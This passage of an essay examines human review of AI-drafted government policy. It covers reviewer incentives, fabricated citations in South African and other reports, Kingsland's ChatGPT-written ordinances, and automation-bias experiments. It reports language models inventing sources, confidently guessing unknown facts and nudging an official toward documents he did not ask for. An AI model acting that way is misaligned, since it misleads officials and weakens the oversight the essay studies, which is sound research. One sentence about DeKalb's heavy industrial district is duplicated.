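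Making approvers bear more of the harm, as legal duties to examine a draft partly do, can encourage them to check, but the penalty has to grow as the drafts improve. Keeping E at 0.6 takes a penalty of 2 when 80% of the AI's proposals are suitable, 5 when 90% are, and 59 when 99% are. Rewards have the same problem. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, reports that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear. If careful review changes the result in only one of a thousand drafts, the bonus for an accurate result must be very large to keep a reviewer careful on all of them.

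However, less checking doesn't always lead to more bad approvals. Once about 96% of the AI's proposals are suitable, the approver in the model makes fewer bad approvals than she did with the human drafter, even though she barely checks. A government can undo that improvement by approving more proposals. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a review agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, and its harmful approvals still rise by half.

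### Approvers who cannot learn, and approvers who trust too much

In the model, the approver can always learn more by putting in more effort. Some approvers can't, however much effort they could realistically make. A part-time council member, for example, can't learn enough engineering before a vote to judge a drainage plan. For her E is zero, and a penalty affects only whether she accepts the draft. If four in five proposals are suitable, she should accept everything when the penalty for a bad approval is below 4 and refuse everything when it is above 4. In either case she decides without reading the draft, so holding her responsible won't improve it unless she can find someone else to read it for her.

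The approver in the model also knows how good the drafter is. Suppose instead that she believes 95% of the AI's proposals are suitable when only 80% are. With the penalty of 2, her effort drops from 0.6 to 0.15, and her chance of approving an unsuitable proposal rises from 0.08 to 0.17. Huang and colleagues likewise find that overestimating the AI makes workers delegate more to it and check less than they should. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats this misperception as one factor in whether a better AI improves the joint result.

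In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer. It checked short financial briefs of nine figures each, under instructions that set a penalty for every lookup and every missed error. In 30% of the briefs, one figure was wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Across the experiment, it corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so misplaced trust did harm by keeping it from checking. Ministers don't have such explicit penalties to weigh, so this is better evidence for the logic of the model than for how officials behave.

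An approver would have to audit many drafts to learn a model's true error rate. In one of Lijo's examples, a missed error takes ten hours to fix, and checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below that threshold, the approver would have to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. An agency that issued 30 major rules a year would need almost twelve years to audit that many, and would surely have replaced the model by then.

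### Whether saving labour means giving up review

The approver described so far checks less because she gains less from checking. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that agencies also have to check less for AI to save them any work. They write about policing, but their argument applies to any public body that uses language models for analysis.

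Relins and Birks begin with older, single-purpose tools. When a tool gives an officer a risk score, she checks whether it makes sense given what she knows about the case, without redoing the calculation. The tool's known error rate helps her decide how much weight to give the score. A language model, however, writes the analysis that she would otherwise have written. To find a mistake in it, she must already know the right analysis or work it out herself, so either she didn't need the model or she has done the work it was supposed to save her. Relins and Birks conclude that the promised automation is "achievable only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed". They would pause operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks.

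They add that a reviewer can't instead judge the draft by how well it is argued, as a supervisor might with a colleague's report, because language models can write just as fluently when they are wrong.

The strongest reply to Relins and Birks's argument is that people can often check an answer much faster than they could produce it. A lawyer may take a day to find the statute that authorises a rule, but ten minutes to read the section once somebody else has found it. The argument therefore works only where checking means repeating the analysis.

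In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected realistic work tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including government jobs, and had other professionals compare human and AI results. For the 220 tasks in their main comparison, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a finished version. OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the expert if nobody checked its output. If an expert reviewed each attempt and redid those that fell short of human work, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, or 1.39 times if the expert let the model keep trying.

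GPT-5 is now an old model, and experts should have to redo fewer tasks with newer ones. But review time limits how much any model can speed up the process. As Lijo points out, even an instant and perfect draft would make the reviewed process only about 3.7 times as fast (404 divided by 109). This supports what Relins and Birks say about the most dramatic promises, which depend on leaving out the review. It also shows that an agency can keep a full review and still save most of an expert's time if the drafts are good enough.

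The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because Patwardhan and colleagues don't count the time spent reviewing the human's work, and governments review human drafts too. If both versions get the same 109-minute review, a perfect AI draft makes the process 4.7 times as fast. But 109 minutes is how long graders took to judge a piece of work, and finding everything wrong with it may take longer. The figures also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which matters a great deal for a safety rule.

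### Which parts of a policy are cheaper to check than to write

Ahuja (2026) argues in *The Checking Problem* that AI is worthwhile even if a person reviews everything, provided that checking takes much less effort than producing, as in copying set facts out of a long document. It is not worthwhile when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, as in work that depends on judgement. Ahuja tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services. They made no errors in extracting set facts, but got about 11% of items wrong when classifying clients under a regulation. Requiring the AI to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share of output that needed review from 100% to 49%, and in 17 of 20 set-ups the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit. For summaries of real company filings, however, the stated confidence was almost no help in identifying what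 was correct. Ahuja measured how much output needed review, not how long the review took, so the conclusion about which work makes AI worthwhile is an inference, though a sensible one.

A policy draft contains both kinds of work. In the 200-page brake rule, the easy checks cover sources, quotations, arithmetic, and whether the legal text matches the preamble. Each has a definite answer elsewhere in the draft or outside it, and checking takes far less time than the writing did. The reply to Relins and Birks holds for these checks, and more easily if the drafter supplies page numbers and a working spreadsheet.

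An approver can read a cited legal section quickly, but confirming that no later court decision has narrowed it takes a fresh search. Checking systems can also miss errors in applying a rule to facts. Ahuja's own answer key wrongly recorded that one client met a set of size thresholds, and no automated check caught the error. Ahuja found it only after noticing that a result looked implausible.

For predictions and omissions, Relins and Birks are mostly right. A reviewer can recalculate the cost estimate in an hour, but if it assumes that an inspection takes 40 minutes, she needs new data or help from somebody who knows rail yards to judge whether that is realistic. Missing evidence is even harder to check for. To confirm that the draft hasn't left out relevant accidents, such as those on steep mountain routes, she has to search the records herself, which is most of the work a careful drafter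 would have done.

A policy also involves a choice between aims, such as how much freight delay to accept to prevent a derailment. AI saves little labour here, because the official has to make that choice whoever writes the draft. She may need only a page to make it, if the page describes the alternatives fairly. But if a language model wrote that page too, her staff could spend as long checking whether it left out a better alternative as they would writing the page themselves.

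## The faults in AI-drafted policy and who is able to find them

Which faults a government catches in a draft depends on who reads it. The table sorts faults by what it takes to find them, using the imagined rule on brake inspections as the example.

| Fault | Example | Who can find it | Could a lay approver? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented source | The rule cites an accident study that doesn't exist | Anyone who searches a library catalogue | Yes |
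| Missing or misquoted legal text | The rule relies on a section that Congress has repealed | A lawyer | Sometimes, if the gap is obvious |
| Term that doesn't fit the place | The rule requires inspections at yards that have no inspectors | Someone who works there | Only with local knowledge |
| Wrong prediction of effects | The rule assumes that longer intervals won't cause derailments | A brake engineer with accident data | Rarely |
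| Unstated value choice or omitted option | The rule never considers keeping the old interval on mountain routes | Someone who knows the alternatives | Yes, once somebody sets them out |

Some faults don't fit neatly into one of these rows. For example, a library search will show that a cited study exists, but it may take an engineer to see that the study measured something else and doesn't support the claim.

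### Invented sources

Language models sometimes cite sources that do not exist. References have a rigid form (author, year, title, journal), so a model can imitate one without a real source. The reference may combine a real researcher and a real journal with an article that the researcher never wrote. Even an expert may not notice this by reading, but anyone can search for the article to check whether it exists. At three minutes a search, a list of 60 references takes three hours to check.

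South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy without catching such references. The cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March 2026. The draft appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April, and the public had until 10 June to respond. Solly Malatsi, the minister for communications and digital technologies, withdrew it on 26 April.

allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) carries his statement. After "revelations" that the reference list contained fictitious sources, the department made its own inquiries and confirmed them. Malatsi didn't say how many there were or who had exposed them. He thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. That is an inference about the references, and it leaves open how much of the policy itself a language model wrote.

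Any member of the cabinet could have found the problem with the references by using a search engine, but ministers reasonably assume that somebody in the department has already checked them. Malatsi promised "consequence management" for the drafters and for the department's quality assurance staff. He announced nothing similar for the cabinet, which had approved the same document. He also said the lapse proved the need for vigilant human oversight. But the draft had already passed through people in both the department and the cabinet, and apparently either none of them had looked up the sources or none had acted on what they found.

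Malatsi withdrew the whole policy instead of deleting the false references and carrying on with the consultation. He said he did this because the failure had compromised the policy's integrity and credibility. This seems right, because if nobody checked whether the sources existed, a reader has little reason to believe that anybody checked the claims attached to them.

Similar cases came to light in 2025. In the United States, the news site NOTUS found that at least seven sources cited in the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) commission's report on children's health did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. In Norway, the municipality of Tromsø used AI to help prepare a report about closing schools, and a local newspaper discovered that some of the report's sources were invented. In Canada, an education plan for Newfoundland and Labrador contained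 at least 15 citations that journalists could not trace. One was for a nonexistent film used as a sample citation in a university style guide.

Journalists found the faults in all three of the 2025 cases after publication. A fault can therefore be easy to find and still get past every official who handles the document. The cases don't show how often officials miss fabricated citations, because the ones they remove before publication don't make the news.

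### Errors in legal text

A legal error can be a single familiar word. Lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives report that AI-written text sometimes confuses a tax credit with a tax deduction. A credit reduces the tax a person owes, while a deduction reduces the income that is taxed. For someone in the 22% tax bracket, a $1,000 credit is worth $1,000 and a $1,000 deduction is worth $220. Someone who owes no income tax gets nothing from the deduction, but may get a payment from the credit if the law makes it refundable. The mistake therefore changes both who benefits from the bill and how much it costs.

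A member of Congress who had promised voters a credit could catch this by reading the bill. But members mostly read summaries, and a summary that mentions "tax relief" would be accurate for either version. A tax lawyer would see the problem at once. The House has a professional drafting office to look for such problems, but its lawyers already have a heavy workload. A small city may have one attorney, who also handles its contracts and lawsuits.

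Missing text is sometimes easier to notice. Gemini's sample rule at the Transportation Department seemed to have no regulatory text, a gap that even a lay reader could spot. A missing definition is much harder to notice because the sentences around it still read smoothly.

The Congressional Research Service, which provides nonpartisan research to members of Congress, tested how well six language models summarise legislation. Fewer than 3% of the 3,000 bill summaries met the service's standards.

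This striking result is hard to interpret because a summary can fail a professional standard by misstating the law, leaving out a section or using the wrong format, and only some of these failures would mislead a legislator. The service's director, Karen Donfried, discussed the test at a hearing of the Committee on House Administration, but the committee's published highlights don't identify the models, the date of the test or the method of scoring. Models have improved quickly, so the figure is a poor guide to what the best ones can do in December 2026. To find out how often current models make misleading errors, the service could run the same bills through them and publish the reasons for each failure.

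Donfried told the committee that she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models to produce analysis" for members, and advised them to come to her staff first. She has an institutional interest in that advice, since members who trust chatbots need her service less. But her staff have also broken the work of summarising a bill into steps and are looking for ones that AI can do, starting with identifying which bills are about to reach the floor. She also hopes to train a model on legislative data if the Library of Congress gets the money for a platform.

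Errors in summaries matter because many legislators decide from the summary alone, and they can't find an error without comparing the summary with the bill.

### Kingsland, Georgia

The most detailed record of AI-drafted law comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in south-east Georgia. Steven Hsieh, a freelance reporter, sent 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their policies. Some refused, many didn't answer and a few sent screenshots. Only Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, supplied an export of his ChatGPT history, which contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Transformer published Hsieh's investigation, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, in November 2026. It describes how one unusually open official worked, so readers can't infer from it how common his methods are.

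Spell often does jobs that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He used a free ChatGPT account, at first mostly to revise emails. According to *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French account of the investigation, his use grew from a few sessions a week in 2024 to several exchanges almost every weekday by spring 2025. Around then, Kingsland began regularly adopting ordinances, resolutions and internal policies that ChatGPT had written substantial parts of.

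**The data centre ordinance.** On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT a set of data centre rules proposed in DeKalb County and told it to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. DeKalb County is in metropolitan Atlanta and has more than 700,000 residents. According to Guillaud, Spell accepted ChatGPT's suggestions within minutes and added no wording of his own.

The council passed the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March 2026. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that before the vote, one member said they didn't know who had put it together, "but that's really good work". The praise is understandable, because the ordinance looked like the work of a professional planning department. It sorted data centres by size, kept large ones 500 feet from homes in most cases, limited noise and required plans for power and water. Much of it probably was professional work, since ChatGPT had DeKalb's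 proposal to adapt.

The ordinance allowed data centres of more than 100,000 square feet only in light and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). ChatGPT probably carried the term over from DeKalb County, whose *Data Center Text Amendment* lists a "Heavy Industrial (M-2)" district and uses similar size categories.

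DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* lists a "Heavy Industrial (M-2)" district and uses similar size categories, so ChatGPT probably carried the term over.

A Kingsland planner could have found this mistake by checking the city's zoning code. A council member who had sat through enough rezoning votes might have caught it too, but a newcomer would have had no reason to doubt that the district existed. The mistake may have made little practical difference, because the city does have a light industrial district where large data centres could apply for a permit. It matters more because it suggests that nobody had compared the ordinance with the existing code.

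DeKalb County was more cautious with its own proposal. Its commission began discussing the rules in July 2025, while a moratorium on data centre applications was in place, and unanimously rejected them in June 2026, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). Kingsland went from an AI prompt to a law in eleven weeks, using rules that DeKalb was still debating.

The most serious fault was procedural. Georgia requires local governments to hold a public hearing before they change zoning rules, and to advertise it in a local newspaper 15 to 45 days ahead. Kingsland passed the ordinance without holding a hearing. Even a perfect draft would not have prevented this, and a council member could have read every line without discovering it. Finding the fault took someone who knew the procedure and asked whether the city had followed it.

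Eleven days after the vote, the businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a river conservation group. Later that day, while drafting a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to reword something "without sound like we broke the law". He maintains a hearing may not have been necessary.

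The city's public notice was more contrite. In it, Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city said it needed to look again at how the ordinance fitted its zoning regulations (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026). The city proposed that the council consider a 90-day suspension at its meeting on 11 May. The council later rescinded the ordinance (Downing, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, 2026).

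Governments also make this mistake without reported use of AI. GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers due legal issues* (2025) describes another Georgia county that repealed its data centre rules because it had advertised the changes too late. So the missing hearing can't be blamed entirely on ChatGPT. But Spell was doing work that a lawyer might otherwise have done, and a lawyer would have been more likely to ask about the hearing.

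Kingsland's ordinance on backflow, which is water running the wrong way through the pipes, took even less time to draft. In October 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT a simple request and got a first draft. ChatGPT offered to turn it into a fully formatted ordinance, and he replied "yes" 40 seconds later. He also said yes when it offered a resolution setting fees and inspection schedules, and then a guide for staff and customers. The session lasted about three minutes, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later.

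The package included a $25 annual registration fee. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that it should have been a one-time charge, and didn't recognise another of the fees. Over ten years, a customer would pay $250 instead of $25 because of the mistake. A council member could easily understand "$25 a year", but would have no reason to suspect it without knowing what the water department meant to charge. The superintendent knew, and needed no legal training or data to see the error.

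Spell told Hsieh that he and his staff review every ordinance, and that they use ChatGPT's text as is if it needs no changes. The chat logs can't disprove this, because they don't record what anyone read during the two weeks before the vote. Reviewers may have left the text almost unchanged because they read it closely and liked it. But either nobody showed the fees to the superintendent, or the superintendent missed a mistake that was obvious later. And when Hsieh asked what some terms in another resolution referred to, Spell said that one would have to ask ChatGPT where they came from.

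A professional could find some of the faults without local knowledge. In March 2025, Spell asked ChatGPT for rules on tiny houses that would limit their effect on existing neighbourhoods. Hsieh showed the result to a planning official from another county, who found many of the provisions vague. One set a minimum distance from other homes but left unclear whether to measure to the nearest house or to the property line. On a large lot, the two measurements could differ greatly.

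The data centre ordinance drew close scrutiny mainly because it became controversial. Tovey's proposal threatened a forest, which gave residents and environmental groups a reason to study rules the council had passed without dissent. The backflow ordinance posed no such threat, and its mistaken fee seems to have attracted no public attention until a reporter asked about it. Routine policies probably contain many faults of this kind, whether or not AI drafted them, because few people outside the government have a reason to look.

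### Wrong predictions of effects

A number in a draft often contains a prediction. Kingsland's 500-foot distance between large data centres and homes implies that the noise will be tolerable at 500 feet, or at 300 feet where the ordinance allowed it. That depends on the generators, the cooling fans and how quiet the area was before. An acoustic engineer could measure these things and estimate the noise at those distances, but a council member can only judge whether 500 feet sounds like a lot.

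Kingsland's 500-foot figure matches a distance in DeKalb's proposal, and there is no sign that anyone in Kingsland worked out whether it was right for them, though nobody has shown that it is wrong.

Water and electricity raise harder questions. Captain William Dull, who commands the nearby naval submarine base, wrote to Kingsland's mayor about Tovey's project. The Current's *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (2026) reports that he warned a data centre could affect the area's aquifers and that the electric grid might not carry the load without higher costs or instability. He asked the city to wait so that his staff could investigate. Tovey withdrew the request a few days later, on 4 May, so the city did not have to determine whether Dull's concerns were justified.

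Dull didn't claim to have the answer, but he had staff who could look for one and a strong interest in the result, which is more than most commenters have. His letter also shows why lay approvers rarely catch wrong predictions. Even a well-resourced institution that suspected a problem needed more time and data to tell how bad it was.

None of the published cases described here is about a proven error of prediction, but this is only weak evidence that the predictions in AI drafts are accurate. A journalist can expose a fabricated citation in an afternoon, while a bad forecast of water use may take years to affect well levels noticeably, and by then people may blame a drought. The public record of faults in AI-drafted policy therefore overrepresents the ones that are easy to find.

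### Unstated choices and missing options

The Kingsland ordinance required data centres to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of continually drawing more. It also let the city manager, who had prompted ChatGPT, waive the requirement. A single official could therefore exempt a data centre from one of the ordinance's main protections for the water supply.

There may be good reasons for a waiver, such as a cooling system that uses no water. Who should have the power to grant one is a political question, and council members are well qualified to answer it. They could have given themselves that power, or required a public explanation for each waiver. To do so, they only needed to notice the clause and understand what closed-loop cooling does. It would have been enough for staff to write in their report that "this lets the manager exempt a data centre from the water rules".

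Guillaud reports that ChatGPT in effect wrote new rules on zoning exceptions, employee benefits and the city manager's own powers. When Spell gave few details, ChatGPT filled the gaps. A human drafter fills gaps too, but the council can ask that person why. If a model picked a fee or a deadline because similar documents contain one, there may be no reason behind the choice, even if the model can produce a plausible one when asked.

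ChatGPT's habit of proposing the next step made this more likely. From April 2025, it ended more than half of its replies to Spell with a specific suggestion. He didn't accept every suggestion, but each presented a particular document as the obvious next step, and he could accept it with one word. Nothing in the backflow session suggests that he considered whether the city needed a new fee schedule.

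Omitted options are the hardest faults to find by reading a draft, because the draft contains no trace of them. When Spell had ChatGPT rewrite an ordinance, he didn't ask whether Kingsland should adopt data centre rules now or pause applications while it studied the subject. Camden County, which surrounds the city, adopted a six-month moratorium in May. The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reports that county commissioner Cody Smith thought the county's own data centre ordinance was "rushed-through" and needed work. He wrote a three-page resolution for a moratorium instead.

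Smith didn't claim to be an expert on data centres. He said he wanted to put the issue before people who knew more, and he ruled out consultants whose business is bringing data centres to places. His case is good evidence that a lay approver can find a missing option. He found it by doubting that the county was ready, which required knowledge of the county but very little knowledge of data centres. However, he already had an alternative in mind. A council member who has never heard of a moratorium is unlikely to notice that a draft leaves it out.

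### Whether better models leave only the hidden faults

As models improve, the faults that anyone can spot may disappear first, leaving mistakes that only an expert would find. Fabricated citations seem especially likely to disappear, because a program can look up every title in a catalogue before a person sees the draft, and a developer can use the same check to train a model. It is much harder to check automatically whether a draft has left out the best alternative, because there is no list of right answers.

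The best current models still guess, at widely different rates. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on factual questions they can't answer correctly. In its November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the firm found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of those questions at maximum effort. The October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

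These rates apply only to the facts a model doesn't know, not to all its answers. Suppose a draft depends on 100 facts, and a model knows 90 of them. At a guessing rate of 59%, it would fill in about six of the other ten with false statements. At 4%, it would usually fill in none and admit to the gaps. An approver can fill an admitted gap by asking somebody, but has to find a false statement before correcting it. The rate may be lower in practice if the model can search for the facts, and higher if the official demands a complete draft. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available, so greater ability hasn't reliably meant less guessing.

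Which faults disappear first as models improve may also depend less on expertise than on whether the right answer is written down. A model given Kingsland's zoning code could find that the city has no heavy industrial district. One given Georgia's zoning law could do a lawyer's job by warning the manager to schedule a hearing. But only the superintendent may have known the intended water fee, and even an extremely capable model can't look up a figure that isn't written down. It could prompt the user for it, if it detected that it needed to. So better models might eliminate many legal errors and still leave a $25 mistake that one employee could easily have corrected.

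Ahuja's tests on financial documents fit this pattern, since the models made no errors when extracting set facts but often misclassified clients. But the tests compare tasks at one point in time, so they can't show what happens as models improve. No published study appears to have tracked different kinds of fault in policy drafts across several generations of models. Newer models also have more expert knowledge than older ones, and one with access to the full accident records might notice the missing mountain routes before a tired engineer did. The claim that only expert-level faults will remain is therefore plausible but unproven.

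Even if every kind of fault becomes rarer, approvers will lose a useful warning when visible faults, such as fabricated citations, disappear. In South Africa, false references led the minister to withdraw the entire policy, including any deeper mistakes it contained.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 drafts have a serious hidden fault, and that ten of those also have a fabricated citation. If reviewers catch every fabricated citation and send those drafts to an expert who finds everything else, the other ten faulty drafts get through. Now suppose a better model never invents a source and produces only 15 drafts with a hidden fault. Without a fabricated citation to alert them, reviewers don't call the expert, and all 15 get through. The government approves more faulty drafts than before, even though the model produces fewer. It would approve fewer only if the new model produced fewer than ten.

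This example assumes that reviewers call an expert only when they find something embarrassing. A department could instead send every important draft, or a random sample of them, to an expert. The hours it no longer spends on reference lists could cover some of that work. Otherwise its approvers will read drafts with perfect references and correct section numbers, and will have even less reason than the Kingsland council did to suspect a problem.

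## What experiments show about people reviewing AI output

People who review AI output sometimes accept faulty output even when they have the evidence to find the fault. Researchers first described this in aviation, later in medicine, and have recently begun to test it on text from language models. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and reject good output. Some ways of arranging a review help them tell good output from bad.

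### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Suppose a Transportation Department lawyer has accident records open on her desk that contradict a figure in Gemini's draft. If she keeps the figure anyway, she makes what psychologists call a commission error. If she skips a paragraph because the department's checking software raised no alert about it, she risks an omission error.

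A lawyer with no accident records and no knowledge of brakes might accept the same figure without bias, because nothing he knew contradicted it. A colleague who knows brakes could supply the expertise he lacks. The lawyer with the records open already had the information she needed to question the figure.

Accepting output unchecked can also be reasonable when a model is rarely wrong and each check takes a long time. An experiment that shows people only incorrect output can't distinguish this justified trust from bias. Better experiments mix correct and incorrect output and measure whether people accept the correct output more often. They also detect algorithm aversion, in which people reject machine advice that is better than their own judgment.

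Selective adherence means following advice only when it fits one's prejudices. A minister who dislikes regulation might readily approve a draft that relaxes brake inspections but demand sources for one that tightens them. Warning him about AI would probably do little, since he may well treat a civil servant's draft the same way.

Loss of skill through disuse takes longer to appear. An engineer who lets a model work out inspection intervals for two years may no longer be able to do it herself. Hiring experts doesn't prevent this, because experts can also lose skills they stop using.

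### Officials and professionals before 2025

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, the best known on public-sector decisions. In the first, participants assessing teachers were given a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence they had. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

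The second experiment gave the same result but also showed selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, showed neither pattern. It took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

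These results offer limited reassurance because the experiments tested whether people defer to a machine more than to a human expert. Someone who blindly followed both would show no automation bias on this measure but would still review AI drafts poorly.

Police officers showed a milder form of selective adherence. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. An officer who does this will catch only the system errors that conflict with what the officer already believes.

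The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. One group decided alone. Another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who performed well.

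Participants followed the two systems equally often, but did not follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion.

But the discriminatory "generic" AI still affected decisions. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The researchers had warned the professionals that the generic AI used gender and nationality and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, yet its grades influenced them as much as the fair AI's did. So reviewers can ignore most of what an AI recommends and still pick up its bias, even after a specific and accurate warning.

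The EU Policy Lab concludes in its 2025 summary of the experiment that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. Interviews suggest one reason. The 13 participants interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. An official who approves regulations is in a similar position, and may wait years to learn whether a rule worked.

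### How people handle text from language models

The systems in those experiments produced a score or a recommendation, whereas a language model produces paragraphs of confident prose, which might make its errors harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

The indirect evidence mostly supports the concern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. A regulation's preamble is a very long explanation, so it may well have the same effect on an approver. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on about 65%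 of the answers that a model worded confidently. Even with GPT-4o, the most accurate model in that study, people had nearly a 10% chance of relying on a wrong answer that it had worded confidently.

Writers seem to judge a model's sentences separately from its claims. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who wrote with an AI that suggested text. They readily accepted suggestions they only loosely agreed with, partly because they thought they could edit them later. They also praised the sentences regardless of the opinions expressed, and one writer called them "perfectly constructed". But some refused the suggestions after noticing that they leaned one way.

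When readers compare whole documents, they rate AI text about as highly as human text. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave research proposals by AI systems an average of 3.51, essentially the same as proposals by human experts. They scored the AI proposals lowest on feasibility, timeline and awareness of risk, with an average of 3.24. The AI plans tended to be too ambitious, with unrealistic schedules. The reviewers could see these faults of prediction because they knew how long such research takes.

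The study closest in subject to policy drafting is *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), in which three experts ranked recommendations on China's social security system without knowing whether a researcher or a model had written them. Such rankings measure which text experts prefer, not whether they find its faults. Officials can like a draft and still miss what is wrong with it, as the Kingsland council did with its data centre ordinance.

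Reviewers' habits may matter as much as the text they review. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted false information in a model's answers and recorded how people used them. People whose work contained little of the false information tended to read the task carefully first, check the answer and edit what they pasted, while those whose work contained more kept returning to the model's answer as they worked. This is a correlation, so making careless reviewers read the task first might not make them more careful.

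Some evidence from real work is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which physicians received material a chatbot had prepared before the consultation. A classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of physicians who hadn't received it, which suggests that they weren't copying the material. But the material contained no planted errors, so the trial can't show how many the physicians would have caught.

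### Which aids help reviewers find errors

The most promising result comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), a study in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal, and each then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four contained planted faults: a made-up theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a wrong interpretation of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. In the main comparison of 129 students, half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

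| | Accept or reject only | Accept or reject with a written reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

The small rise for sound suggestions could be due to chance, but the fall for faulty ones was too large to be. The students who wrote reasons therefore became better at telling sound suggestions from faulty ones, rather than just more suspicious. All four kinds of fault misled them less often, including the fictitious references.

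However, the students accepted two in five of the faulty suggestions, often for thin reasons such as "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable". Some rejected faulty suggestions as unnecessary without mentioning what was wrong. Students were most likely to name the real fault when it was an error of logic, which they could see on the page. In government, an official who strikes out a bad paragraph as unnecessary won't warn anyone that the same mistake may affect the rest of the draft.

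Reviewers need to do the extra work when they accept AI output as well as when they reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong figures, probably because accepting a figure was less work. Government clearance often makes accepting easier too. At the Transportation Department, an office can concur with a draft or comment on it, and a comment creates work for both the office that writes it and the one that must resolve it. Tao and colleagues' result suggests that offices that concur should also be asked for reasons.

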